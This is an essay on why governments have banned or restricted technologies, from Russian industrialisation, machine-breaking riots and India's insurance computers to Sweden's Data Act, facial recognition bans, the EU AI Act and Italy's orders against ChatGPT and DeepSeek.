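In 1856 Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia. Alexander II, who had become tsar the year before, began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs in 1861. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute these changes to the outside threat, since defeat had shown the tsar that a backward country was open to attack.

Coşgel and colleagues object to the timing, because officials went on resisting industry for a quarter of a century after the war ended in 1856. In the late 1860s and 1870 the Russian Industrial Society, a business lobby, asked for tariffs on iron, better canals and proper industrial statistics. The government did not agree until the 1880s, and it turned down many other requests.

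Coşgel and colleagues think the makeup of the bureaucracy had to change first. In 1854, hereditary landowners made up 76% of the State Council, the top layer of the bureaucracy. Their share fell to 65% in 1864, 54% in 1874 and 38% in 1884, and then leveled off. By the 1880s the tsar could collect taxes through officials who had no estates to protect. Unlike the landowners, these officials had little reason to stop factories, though they did not especially want them.

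This explanation has two problems. First, the tsar appointed the council's members, so the falling share of landowners may show that he had already changed his mind, or at least that he had more choice than the model gives him. Coşgel and colleagues would answer that he had to choose from people with advanced degrees, and that more of those now came from families without land. Second, industry was already growing before the 1880s. In the figures Coşgel and colleagues cite, manufacturing and mining grew by 4.2% a year from 1860 to 1873, 5.8% from 1874 to 1887 and 8.1% from 1888 to 1900, which looks more like steady acceleration than the effect of removing a barrier in the 1880s.

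The two accounts fit together better if railways are considered separately from the rest of industry. The army needed railways to move troops, and the state began to extend them in the 1860s, soon after the defeat. Tariffs, canals and statistics had no such urgent military use, and could not advance until landowners lost their hold on the government. The outside threat seems to have sped up the technology that helped meet it without doing much for the rest.

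### When the losers are not rulers

Many economists think the people who block a technology are usually those who would lose money from it. Coşgel and colleagues cite a 1996 model by Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull in which people spend years learning to use one technology, and a new one would make their skills worthless. While they have enough political influence, they vote to keep the new technology out. Innovation resumes only as they leave the workforce, and the people who have learned the new technology then have their own skills to protect. In the model, this produces a long cycle of stagnation and growth.

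Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group powerful enough to block a technology should let it in and use its power to take a share of the gains, as long as it expects to keep that power. Blocking makes sense only for a group that expects to lose it. Their example is Britain's landed aristocracy, which kept its political position and accepted industry even though industry lowered the value of land.

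The objection is stronger for aristocrats than for weavers. A weaver's bargaining power often comes from the job, so once a machine replaces the weaver, no one has to keep a promise of compensation. In that case the weaver loses income and power together, for much the same reason Acemoglu and Robinson give for rulers.

Some statistical evidence also supports the economic version. Comin and Hobijn found that a country's institutions affected a technology's spread differently depending on whether it replaced an older one. This is what one would expect if the owners and users of the older technology lobbied against the new one.

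In Shchukin's model, fear of revolution leads landowners in power to build railways rather than block them. The railways make factory owners richer, so they have more to lose if a revolution ends with workers in charge, and they support the existing regime. The more likely a workers' government seems, the less the landowners have to spend to win the factory owners over. The model may help explain why landowners in Prussia eventually promoted industry, but it doesn't explain why rulers such as Francis I had refused it.

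### When each account expects a ban to end

In the basic replacement model, the level of technology has no effect on the ruler's choice, so a ban doesn't weaken over time. It ends when a new ruler takes over, when a foreign threat appears, or when the ruler becomes either so secure that he has nothing to fear or so weak that refusing the technology would put his rule at risk. His successors will block the next technology if they face the same conditions. If rulers have a fixed income from land, the model instead predicts that blocking eventually stops. Each new ruler adopts something and output rises, until the income from land is so small by comparison that no later ruler wants to block anything.

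In the legitimacy model, a ban should end under the same ruler, perhaps without public argument, once the group that the technology harms is no longer useful to him. A foreign threat can also end it. If economic losers are behind a ban, it should last about as long as their skills or political influence do, and a lost war should matter only if it weakens them.

Wars make these predictions hard to tell apart, because a defeat can frighten a ruler and discredit his supporters at the same time. Japan is a partial exception, because the foreign threat came before the change in the ruler's supporters. An American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, and Acemoglu and Robinson report that the drive to industrialize had begun before the old regime fell in 1868. The new government then stripped the great lords of their power.

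## Have governments banned machines to protect jobs?

Governments have banned machines to protect jobs, but each machine did one kind of work, such as weaving ribbons or rolling cigars, and manufacturers often ignored the bans or operated where they didn't apply. The stories of William Lee's refused patent and the drowned inventor of Danzig are too doubtful to use as evidence, which leaves a handful of laws. Parliament gave a reason other than jobs for the oldest, an English act of 1552.

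### England's act against gig mills

A gig mill raises the nap on woollen cloth by running the cloth against a drum covered in teasels, the prickly heads of a thistle-like plant. Before gig mills, workers raised the nap by hand, and shearmen (or croppers) then cut it level with heavy shears.

Parliament passed an act "for the putting down of Gigg-Mills" in a session that ran from 23 January to 15 April 1552, according to the journal of the House of Lords. Lawyers call it the Gig Mills Act 1551, because the English year then began in March. The reason given for the ban in the preamble was that the mills harmed the quality of English cloth.

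Clothmakers kept using the mills. London clothworkers complained about them in the reign of Charles I, and in 1640 royal commissioners listed them among the causes of the trade's decline. When a machine called a gig mill reached Wiltshire in 1802, workers rioted, although Gloucestershire had used similar machinery for some time. The workers asked Parliament to enforce the old act. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes a parliamentary committee's response in 1806. Nobody was sure that the new machine was the one the Tudors had banned. The committee mainly asked whether it spoiled the cloth, and refused to support the ban after concluding that the machine worked at least as well as hand labor.

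The shearmen wanted to keep the act to protect their jobs, but they had to defend it on the grounds of quality, and that argument failed. Parliament had already suspended the old wool laws in 1803. The *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809* then repealed the ban, and the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1810* removed more of the old rules. The ban had been law for 257 years, but clothmakers had clearly disobeyed it for long stretches.

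The act also named only gig mills, so it did not cover the shearing frame, a new invention that threatened shearmen most. Benjamin Gott introduced the frame at Leeds, where it cut the nap and let employers dismiss some of their men.

### Ribbon looms

The jobs motive is much clearer in the bans on the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. In *Capital*, Marx lists these bans and says that riots by ribbon weavers forced the town council of Leiden to prohibit the loom. The Dutch States General restricted it in the 1630s and allowed it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the senate of Hamburg had one burned in public. An imperial edict of 19 February 1685 forbade it throughout Germany, and Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict on 9 February 1719. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

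Some of these dates are uncertain. Marx, who copied from earlier compilers, says that Leiden did not use the loom until 1629, while other accounts have it there by 1604. The repeated edicts still suggest that people were disobeying them, because an emperor has little reason to renew an edict that people obey.

A Prussian *Edict* of 18 July 1749 also suggests that the ban was failing. It ordered magistrates and braid makers' guilds not to turn a man away merely because he was unwilling to work on the mills, as Germans called these looms. Prussia would hardly have needed this rule unless other men were already using the looms, thirty years after Charles VI renewed the ban.

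Basel, which lay outside the emperor's authority after 1648, adopted the multiple loom instead of banning it. Its weavers reconstructed one from the Netherlands around 1670, and Historisches Museum Basel credits that loom with giving them an edge over their French competitors. Cottage weavers in the countryside worked the looms.

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente write that skilled craftsmen resisted many new machines, and that their resistance depended on how hard their town had to compete with other towns. They argue that differences in this competition help explain why England industrialized nearly two centuries before China. Their account adds craftsmen's resistance to the common explanation that industry develops once a market is large enough to repay the cost of new machinery.

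For example, a town might have 100 weavers who each make 10 ribbons a day, so it sells 1,000. A new loom lets each weaver make 40, so the town can cut its price. If the town is isolated, the lower price might double its sales to 2,000, which needs only 50 weavers, so the guild has good reason to ban the loom. If the town has close rivals, the lower price also wins their customers, and sales might rise to 5,000, which needs 125 weavers. If the guild bans the loom and a rival town adopts it, the rival's lower price wins the town's customers and the guild's members lose their work.

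Weavers under a local ban would naturally ask for one that also covered their rivals. This plausibly explains the imperial edict of 1685, which extended Cologne's ban to all of Germany. But the emperor depended on princes and city councils to enforce his edicts, and he had no power over Basel.

### Why Britain hanged machine breakers

Britain protected some machines while it still banned others. In 1769 Parliament made it a capital crime for rioters to destroy mills. In 1788 it passed *An Act for the better and more effectual Protection of Stocking Frames*, on the ground that the frames were "very valuable and expensive Machines". The act punished frame breakers with transportation to a penal colony. The ban on gig mills remained law for another 21 years.

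The Luddites began breaking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Most of them objected to low pay and to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut pieces of cloth, not to the stocking frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. In Yorkshire, however, the croppers attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which did replace them. They had lost the protection of the gig mill act only three years before.

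In March 1812 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men under older laws, for the murder of a mill owner, an attack on another mill and a series of robberies.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey attributes the change to a shift in political power. He argues that rulers had long sided with craftsmen because they feared riots and gained little from faster production. In eighteenth-century Britain, merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines gained influence over Parliament, while the workers who lost from them could not vote. Rivalry with other countries was another reason to allow machines. After machine breakers rioted in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only move them abroad and harm British trade.

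Frey's account fits the period from 1769 to 1812 well, but it explains less well why Parliament left the gig mill act in force until 1809. The most likely reason is that the act did manufacturers little harm until the shearmen tried to enforce it.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The fear that machines would cause riots was reasonable. In 1830 farm workers across England burned barns and smashed machines in the name of a fictional leader, Captain Swing. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) measured how much of this unrest the threshing machine caused. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

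Researchers located machines by searching 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for advertisements that mentioned one, and added those described in Board of Agriculture surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those without a recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

That gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only crop that early machines threshed profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Heavy soil had no such link with unrest before 1830, or with population density or spending on the poor, so the machines are the most likely cause of the difference in riots.

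This method implies that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The figure is so large because most machines never appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes, or 11%, had advertisements that mentioned one. If advertisements recorded 11% of the machines everywhere, there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, and each real machine led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

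The link between machines and riots was weaker where workers had other options. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, since laborers there could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

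Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the uprising. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them. During the riots, some Norfolk magistrates, who lived among the rioters, advised farmers to stop using the machines. In December Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked magistrates who gave such advice and declared that threshing machines deserved the same legal protection as any other machine.

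The riots may have slowed the adoption of machines even though the government refused to ban them. A 2017 draft by Voth and Caprettini, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the riot areas were slower to adopt new technology, and that patenting there slowed too, for decades afterwards. The published article's conclusions do not repeat this finding, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

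### Germany's law against cigar machines

Germany's restriction on cigar-making machines, from July 1933, is the clearest case of a national ban to protect jobs. Sweden and the Netherlands were exporting machines that replaced cigar workers, and the Nazi government, which had promised to end mass unemployment, prohibited them. Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum Mahlberg's *Machine Shop* gives saving jobs as the main purpose, "especially given the propaganda benefit". In 1929, the museum's region, between Offenburg and Emmendingen in Baden, had 263 tobacco plants with about 13,000 workers.

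The trade obeyed the law, apart from makers of cheroots, who kept some machines. About nine in ten tobacco workers in Baden were women, but the government can't have been trying to protect women's employment in general, because that same summer it was offering loans to newly married couples if the wife gave up her job. It more likely wanted to keep poor tobacco villages in work and take the credit for it.

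The ban stayed in force until the 1950s, after the government that made it had fallen. Its original reason had disappeared by the end of the 1930s, when Germany was short of workers. One explanation for the delay is inertia. Another is that small workshops without machines had an interest in keeping larger rivals from buying them.

By the 1950s German cigar makers could no longer keep up with foreign ones. In 1955 the association of cigar producers in Upper Baden had 77 members still producing, and over the next two years 58 of them took government money to close down. Smokers were also switching to cigarettes, so the ban probably didn't cause all of these closures. But the firms that survived had to start with second-hand foreign machines and were short of skilled workers.

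### India's insurance computers

India's limits on computers come closest to a ban on a general purpose technology to protect jobs. The dispute began at the Life Insurance Corporation, a state-owned monopoly. In 1964 it decided to replace punched-card machines with computers in Bombay and Calcutta. In August 1966 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, warned that employees' organizations had resolved to resist the computers physically (Rajya Sabha 1966). In September the main staff union resolved to strike for one day on 25 November.

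The finance minister, Sachindra Chaudhuri, defended the plan in the lower house of parliament on the eve of the strike (Lok Sabha, *Proposed Strike by LIC Employees on 25th November, 1966*, 1966). He said computers would remove 383 jobs and create 225 over three years, a net loss of 158 at a company that hired about 1,500 people a year. He also said no employee would be laid off, lose pay or have to move to another city.

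Opposition members had reasons to doubt him. One recalled that the oil company Caltex had made the same promise, then declared many workers surplus within about three years. Another cited a 1958 agreement between government, employers and unions that required companies to give notice and negotiate before automating. The corporation had made its decision in 1964, but talks had not begun until 1966. The minister offered to discuss anything except whether to have computers.

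On 31 March 1967, India's Lok Sabha voted down a resolution asking the government to ban automation in the insurance corporation, the oil companies and other public and private firms (*Ban on Automation*, 1967). The resolution's mover, who came from Kerala, said 400 engineering graduates there had no work.

The minister said the Bombay computer had been running since November 1965, though Scroll.in, in an extract from a popular history, dates it to 1963. In June 1967 the finance ministry told the Lok Sabha (1967) that the state government of West Bengal opposed the Calcutta computer, and that the matter was for the corporation to deal with. *Thinking Together* (2003), in People's Democracy, the weekly of a communist party that supported the campaign, credits the union with preventing the installation. The state government's opposition must have helped, as did the corporation's monopoly, because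 no rival insurer could buy a computer and take its customers.

India had no national ban. The labor ministry confirmed this in July 1968, according to a Ministry of Railway file summary, though officials continued to screen proposals to import computers. In 1969 the government set up a committee on automation under the economist V. M. Dandekar. Its members included the industrialist Naval Tata, according to the catalog entry for Dandekar, Ramanujam and colleagues (1972), *Report of the Committee on Automation*. Scroll.in reports that the committee accepted that computers would have no major effect on jobs, but recommended that companies justify each one to their workers first. People's Democracy describes the recommendation more strongly, as a duty to negotiate terms with the unions. The government was slow to act, and in March 1973 the labor minister told members that the report was still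 under examination (Lok Sabha, *Effect of computers on employment in organised industries*, 1973).

Meanwhile the number of computers kept rising. The Public Accounts Committee's *Department of Electronics* (1976) counted 30 commercial installations in 1965 and 1966, and an average of 33 computers a year over the next three years, just after the Calcutta dispute. New installations fell in 1970 and rose in 1971. India had 217 computers by August 1974, few for its size, while the United States had nearly 77,000 in 1970.

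Jobs were only one reason for that low number. The country was short of foreign currency, and the finance ministry told the Lok Sabha (1967) that it would consider this before approving payment for the Calcutta machine. In the 1970s a large state company could wait up to seven years to import a computer, a delay Business Standard attributes to the government's belief in self-reliance. The government was also making its own computers, and by March 1975 the state-owned Electronics Corporation of India had installed 35, mostly in government and research bodies. The government would have had little reason to build computers if it was restricting them mainly to save clerks' jobs.

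*History of Computing in India, 1955-2010* (Rajaraman, 2014) dates the changes of direction in Indian computing to 1970, 1978, 1991 and 1998, and attributes them to the ruling party's politics and officials' policies. The unions' resistance to computers ended in negotiated agreements. Bank unions signed their first agreement on computers with employers in 1983, and the following year Rajiv Gandhi's new government eased computer imports. The insurance corporation eventually brought in computers after talks with the union that had opposed them in 1966. Weavers made redundant by new looms had no prospect of such an agreement, which may be why they never stopped resisting.

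### Reserving work for people, 2023 to 2026

Recent measures reserve particular tasks for people and seldom try to keep a technology out of a whole country. Legislators often justify them by citing safety or quality as well as jobs.

| Measure | Work reserved for people | Outcome | Declared reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers' contract, US East and Gulf coasts | Some part in running every terminal and machine | Union members ratified it in February 2025; it runs to September 2030 | Jobs |
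| California bills AB 316 and AB 2286 | A trained operator aboard heavy driverless trucks | Legislature passed both; the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024 | Safety and jobs |
| New York's LOADinG Act | Existing posts in state agencies | Governor signed it in December 2024 | Oversight of automated decisions, and jobs |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Psychotherapy | Governor signed it in August 2025 | Patients' safety, then jobs |
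| Illinois law on community colleges | Teaching courses | Governor signed it in August 2025 | Quality of teaching |
| India's refusal of driverless cars | Driving | Transport minister announced it in 2017 and repeated it in 2023; no statute | Jobs |

The dock contract is the strongest of these protections, though it does not count as a ban because it is a private agreement. It forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, and sets conditions on partly automated machines. The union won it after a three-day strike in October 2024 and public support from Donald Trump, then president-elect. It covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line can't avoid it by switching from one Atlantic port to another. The Pacific coast dockworkers' union instead accepted machines in 1960 in return for guaranteed pay, and its later contracts allowed automated terminals. Economists who say that people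 who lose out to a machine should share in the gains, as Acemoglu and Robinson say of powerful groups, could cite that union as an example.

Both houses of California's legislature passed the truck bills by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. When he vetoed the first, he said that regulators already had enough authority over safety, and he asked the state's labor agency to study how driverless trucks would affect drivers' jobs. Other states were already competing for the driverless trucking business. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston.

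Licensed professions start from a stronger position, because the law already reserves their work for license holders. Illinois's therapy law forbids anyone to offer AI as a therapist but lets licensed therapists use it for paperwork. In its announcement, the state's licensing department listed the jobs of qualified therapists, after patient safety, among the things the law would protect. But states can also loosen these rules. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. If patients and firms can easily use such services across state lines, Illinois will face competition from states like Utah, as German weavers did from Basel.

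### Has job protection alone sustained a national ban?

No government is known to have kept a national ban on a general purpose technology in force solely to protect jobs. Germany's cigar law was national, lasted about two decades and was meant to protect jobs, but it covered machines that only make cigars. The emperor's edicts against ribbon looms also targeted a machine with a single use, and weavers disobeyed them. India restricted computers, which are a general purpose technology, but it never banned them and had reasons besides jobs for limiting them.

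Much of what a general purpose technology does was never anyone's job. The Public Accounts Committee asked Indian departments whether people could have done the work of their computers. The weather service replied with an old estimate that a 24-hour forecast would take 64,000 people calculating around the clock. The space department had to work out a rocket's path within 50 milliseconds. Indian Airlines had needed two to three months to send out its bills, and computers cut that to two or three weeks. Of these three tasks, only the billing had been done by clerks. A government that wants to save jobs therefore has a reason to ban only the uses that replace people.

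A ban on one use can last if it covers everyone who competes in the same market. Driverless cars in India may prove an example, since a taxi passenger in Delhi can't buy a ride from a company in another country. The transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, refused to allow the cars and gave drivers' jobs as his reason. His refusal hasn't been seriously tested, though, because Indian traffic is difficult for automated cars and few companies have pressed to sell them there.

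## Have governments banned technologies to protect privacy?

While Indian unions were resisting computers to protect clerks' jobs, Swedes began to worry about what computers recorded about them. Since then, privacy concerns have led governments to restrict police cameras that recognize faces and chatbots that learn from personal data. None of these measures shut down a whole technology. Nearly all of them covered a single product or use, as a conditional permit does, but only a few ended because the supplier made the changes an authority wanted.

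### Sweden's permits for computer files

By the late 1960s, Swedish authorities ran much of their tax and social security administration on computers. Every resident had a personal number, which made it easy to match files. Companies could buy the data, because Swedish law opens official documents to the public. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how the census of October 1970 turned unease about these practices into a national controversy, although it asked much the same questions as the censuses of 1960 and 1965. The controversy may have been stronger in the newspapers than among the public. In a survey that autumn, 71% of people thought the census was useful and 13% had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though 35% saw a risk that the data would leak.

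In spring 1972, Sweden's three non-socialist parties and the Communists together blocked funding for a central computer register of the population until the country had a data protection law. Some people wanted to ban computer files about individuals altogether. Parliament passed the Data Act on 12 April 1973 as a compromise between critics and the agencies that depended on such files. No other country had a national law of this kind at the time.

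Under Sweden's Data Act of 1973, nobody could set up a computer file of personal data without permission from the new Data Inspection Board, unless parliament or the government had ordered the file. The board considered what data the file would hold, where the data would come from, and how the people in it were likely to feel about it. It had to give permission unless it expected "undue encroachment upon the privacy" of those people. It set the purpose of each file it permitted, and could add conditions on matters such as security and access. Anyone who kept a file without permission risked a fine or up to a year in prison, and could lose the file (Swedish Data Inspection Board, *The Data Act 1973*, 1973, English text with amendments up to 1989).

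The government expected the work to be manageable, estimating that Sweden had 4,000 such files and would add about 500 a year, reaching about 12,500 by 1990. Applications soon exceeded what the law's makers had expected, according to the Swedish Government's *Datainspektionen* (2002), an official inquiry into the board. From the start, the board let people with routine files apply on a short form, which it approved without any real examination. Even so, applications took up so much of its time that it neglected inspections.

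From July 1982, only sensitive files needed permission. For other files, the keeper notified the board, paid an annual fee and received a license that covered any number of files. In 1989, for example, a shop needed only a license to keep a file of its own customers. To keep a file of people who had never bought from it, the shop also needed permission, which the board could give only for special reasons.

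The number of licenses rose from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990, so Sweden had roughly three times as many files as the government had forecast, and probably more. Contrary to its designers' hopes, the change did not free the board for inspections. Applications for permission kept rising because more offices were buying computers and sensitive files were hard to separate from harmless ones.

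In November 1988 the board itself told the justice ministry that the system needed rethinking. It expected computers to become as common at work as telephones during the 1990s, and it wanted general rules for each industry, with penalties for breaking them, instead of advance checks on every file. Changes to the law in 1994 let the board exempt files that followed such rules.

By then the legal definition of a file was also out of date. In *Comments on the EC Data Protection Directive*, Seipel (1996) wrote that legal ideas from the early 1970s were hard to apply to modern databases and global networks. Palme (1998) argued that full enforcement would make almost all of the Swedish part of the internet illegal.

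The Personal Data Act replaced the old law on 24 October 1998 and abolished the permits, which had lasted 25 years. The privacy regulator had been among those asking to cut them back. The Swedish Government's bill, *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), also implemented a 1995 European Union directive. The new law covered all automated processing of personal data and some paper files, so legal protection for privacy became broader as the permits ended.

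### The National Data Center

The United States dropped a plan for a large collection of computer files without passing a law. In 1965 a group of social scientists proposed a national data center, which would store the data that federal statistical agencies collected and make it available to researchers. The Legislative Reference Service, which did research for Congress, reported that the center would have worked somewhat like the Library of Congress. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013), a history by a Census Bureau historian, links the proposal to cheaper computing and to the growth of social programs that needed research.

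Congress treated the center as a threat to privacy. Both houses held hearings between 1966 and 1967 (Holt, *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*), and the government never built it. This was not a ban, because no law stopped an agency or a company from keeping the same records. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) argues that private companies, which were already collecting data on individuals, expanded to fill the gap. If that is right, the hearings affected who held the data more than how much was held.

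Sweden's halt on a central register began in much the same way but ended differently. By 1989 the Data Act itself provided for a central State Personal and Address File, which drew on population and tax records. Both public authorities and private parties could use it.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing their faces with a database of images. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using it. The ban did not apply to private companies or federal agencies. Within months the city had to amend the ordinance because it had also outlawed city-issued phones that unlock when they recognize the user's face. Several other cities adopted bans, and Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the software in places open to the public.

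Some bans on facial recognition lasted less than two years. Virginia approved a ban on its use by local police in 2021 and dropped it in July 2022. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes such reversals to rising crime and to more lobbying by the companies that sell the software. In New Orleans, homicide reports had risen 67% in two years compared with the two years before. The city council repealed its ban on 21 July 2022, after the police superintendent asked it to.

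Lawmakers in both places allowed the software under conditions. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) presents this as a general move from blanket bans to rules. The association represents companies that profit from the change, but the reversals are not in doubt. California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired on schedule at the end of 2022. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports that an attempt in the state senate to make it permanent failed.

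Even so, a city commission in Long Beach, California, wanted a moratorium that same summer, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. San Francisco's ban is still in force.

New Orleans police have not fully followed the city's conditions on facial recognition. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) writes that they still run live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, although they claimed to have paused it. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology. A *Washington Post* investigation revealed the program in 2025.

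### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has a list of prohibited practices, which took effect on 2 February 2025. Besides the social scoring described earlier, the list includes several practices that threaten privacy:

- Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes.
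- Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use a person's face or other biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

Police can use one of the three exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They also need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, except in emergencies. Separate rules allow them to search recorded footage. The Act works as a licensing system for police use of live facial recognition, much as the New Orleans council intended its rules to work.

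In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but also added prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) that such apps exist to humiliate people, "overwhelmingly women", which is a concern for dignity as much as for privacy.

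McNamara called the measure an outright ban on these apps, and an app built only to undress people does have to close. The prohibition also covers general image generators, but according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it applies to them only if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures", such as filtering the training data or teaching the model to refuse.

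EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendment weakens the Act overall. It also objects that European companies can still export systems that the Act prohibits in the EU. A ban can protect privacy in Europe without covering exports, but allowing them makes it harder to claim that the EU considers these systems wrong everywhere.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

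Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT comes closest to a conditional permit. On 20 March a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. Italy was the first Western country to block the chatbot (Fortune, 2025).

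The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, and that it had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check the ages of children who used it.

The Garante listed its demands on 11 April and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them.

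| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tell people, including non-users, how it uses their data | Published fuller information |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited "legitimate interest", which the GDPR also allows |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Offered an online form |
| Let people correct or erase false statements about them | Offered erasure and said correction was technically impossible |
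| Ask users' ages, and later verify them | Asked users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent |
| Run a media campaign to inform the public | Had not yet run one when the service returned |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, after 29 days. OpenAI had changed its notices, forms and sign-in page, but not the model. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, let the service return without deciding whether the training had been lawful.

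On 2 November 2024, Italy's data protection authority decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other violations, that the company had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had failed to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The authority also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

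The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judgment depended on which country's authority had jurisdiction, and the judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European office during the 2023 episode but later opened one in Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* summarizes the court's conclusion as Italy having "no right to judge OpenAI at all". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the procedural loss will have the same practical effect as a loss on the merits.

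The Garante's fine against OpenAI was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). That decision took 19 months, and none of it is still in force. The Garante's earlier temporary order got OpenAI to make changes within four weeks, because the company wanted its Italian users back. But the order only led to changes that a company could make in a month, and it did not settle the Garante's most serious objection, which was that OpenAI trained models on people's data without asking them.

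### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data it collected and where the data went. The companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

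By then the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website, as Bird & Bird notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. People who had already downloaded the app could also keep using it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The order has no end date, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it.

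Similar worries in South Korea led DeepSeek to suspend new downloads there on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's privacy commission. People who already had the app could keep using it. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and appointed a local representative. The commission found that the company had sent users' data abroad, including to China, without their consent, and recommended changes. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped.

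DeepSeek negotiated in South Korea, but in Italy it denied that the law applied to it. Two cases can't show that this decided the outcome, because the regulators also acted differently. The Korean commission had asked for a voluntary pause, while Italy's Garante had issued an order. However, the Garante had used the same kind of order against OpenAI two years earlier, and that order ended within a month because OpenAI complied.

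Neither country banned DeepSeek's model. The company publishes it for anyone to download, so an Italian firm that runs it on its own computers sends no data to China and is not covered by the Garante's order.

### DeepSeek on government devices

Other governments let the public use DeepSeek but banned it from official devices. Texas did so on 31 January 2025, Taiwan and Australia followed within days, and the Czech Republic barred it from public administration that July. South Korea's defense and trade ministries also blocked it on their computers. They kept the blocks even after DeepSeek made changes that satisfied the privacy commission and South Koreans could download the app again.

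Governments that restricted DeepSeek usually cited security. They feared that officials would type confidential information into a service whose owner must cooperate with Chinese intelligence agencies. Privacy and sovereignty are hard to separate here, because both raise concerns about where data goes. Governments have treated other Chinese suppliers similarly. A government that wanted only to protect personal data could run DeepSeek on its own servers. If it refused even that version, it would show that it distrusted the supplier itself.

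### What ended the bans

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
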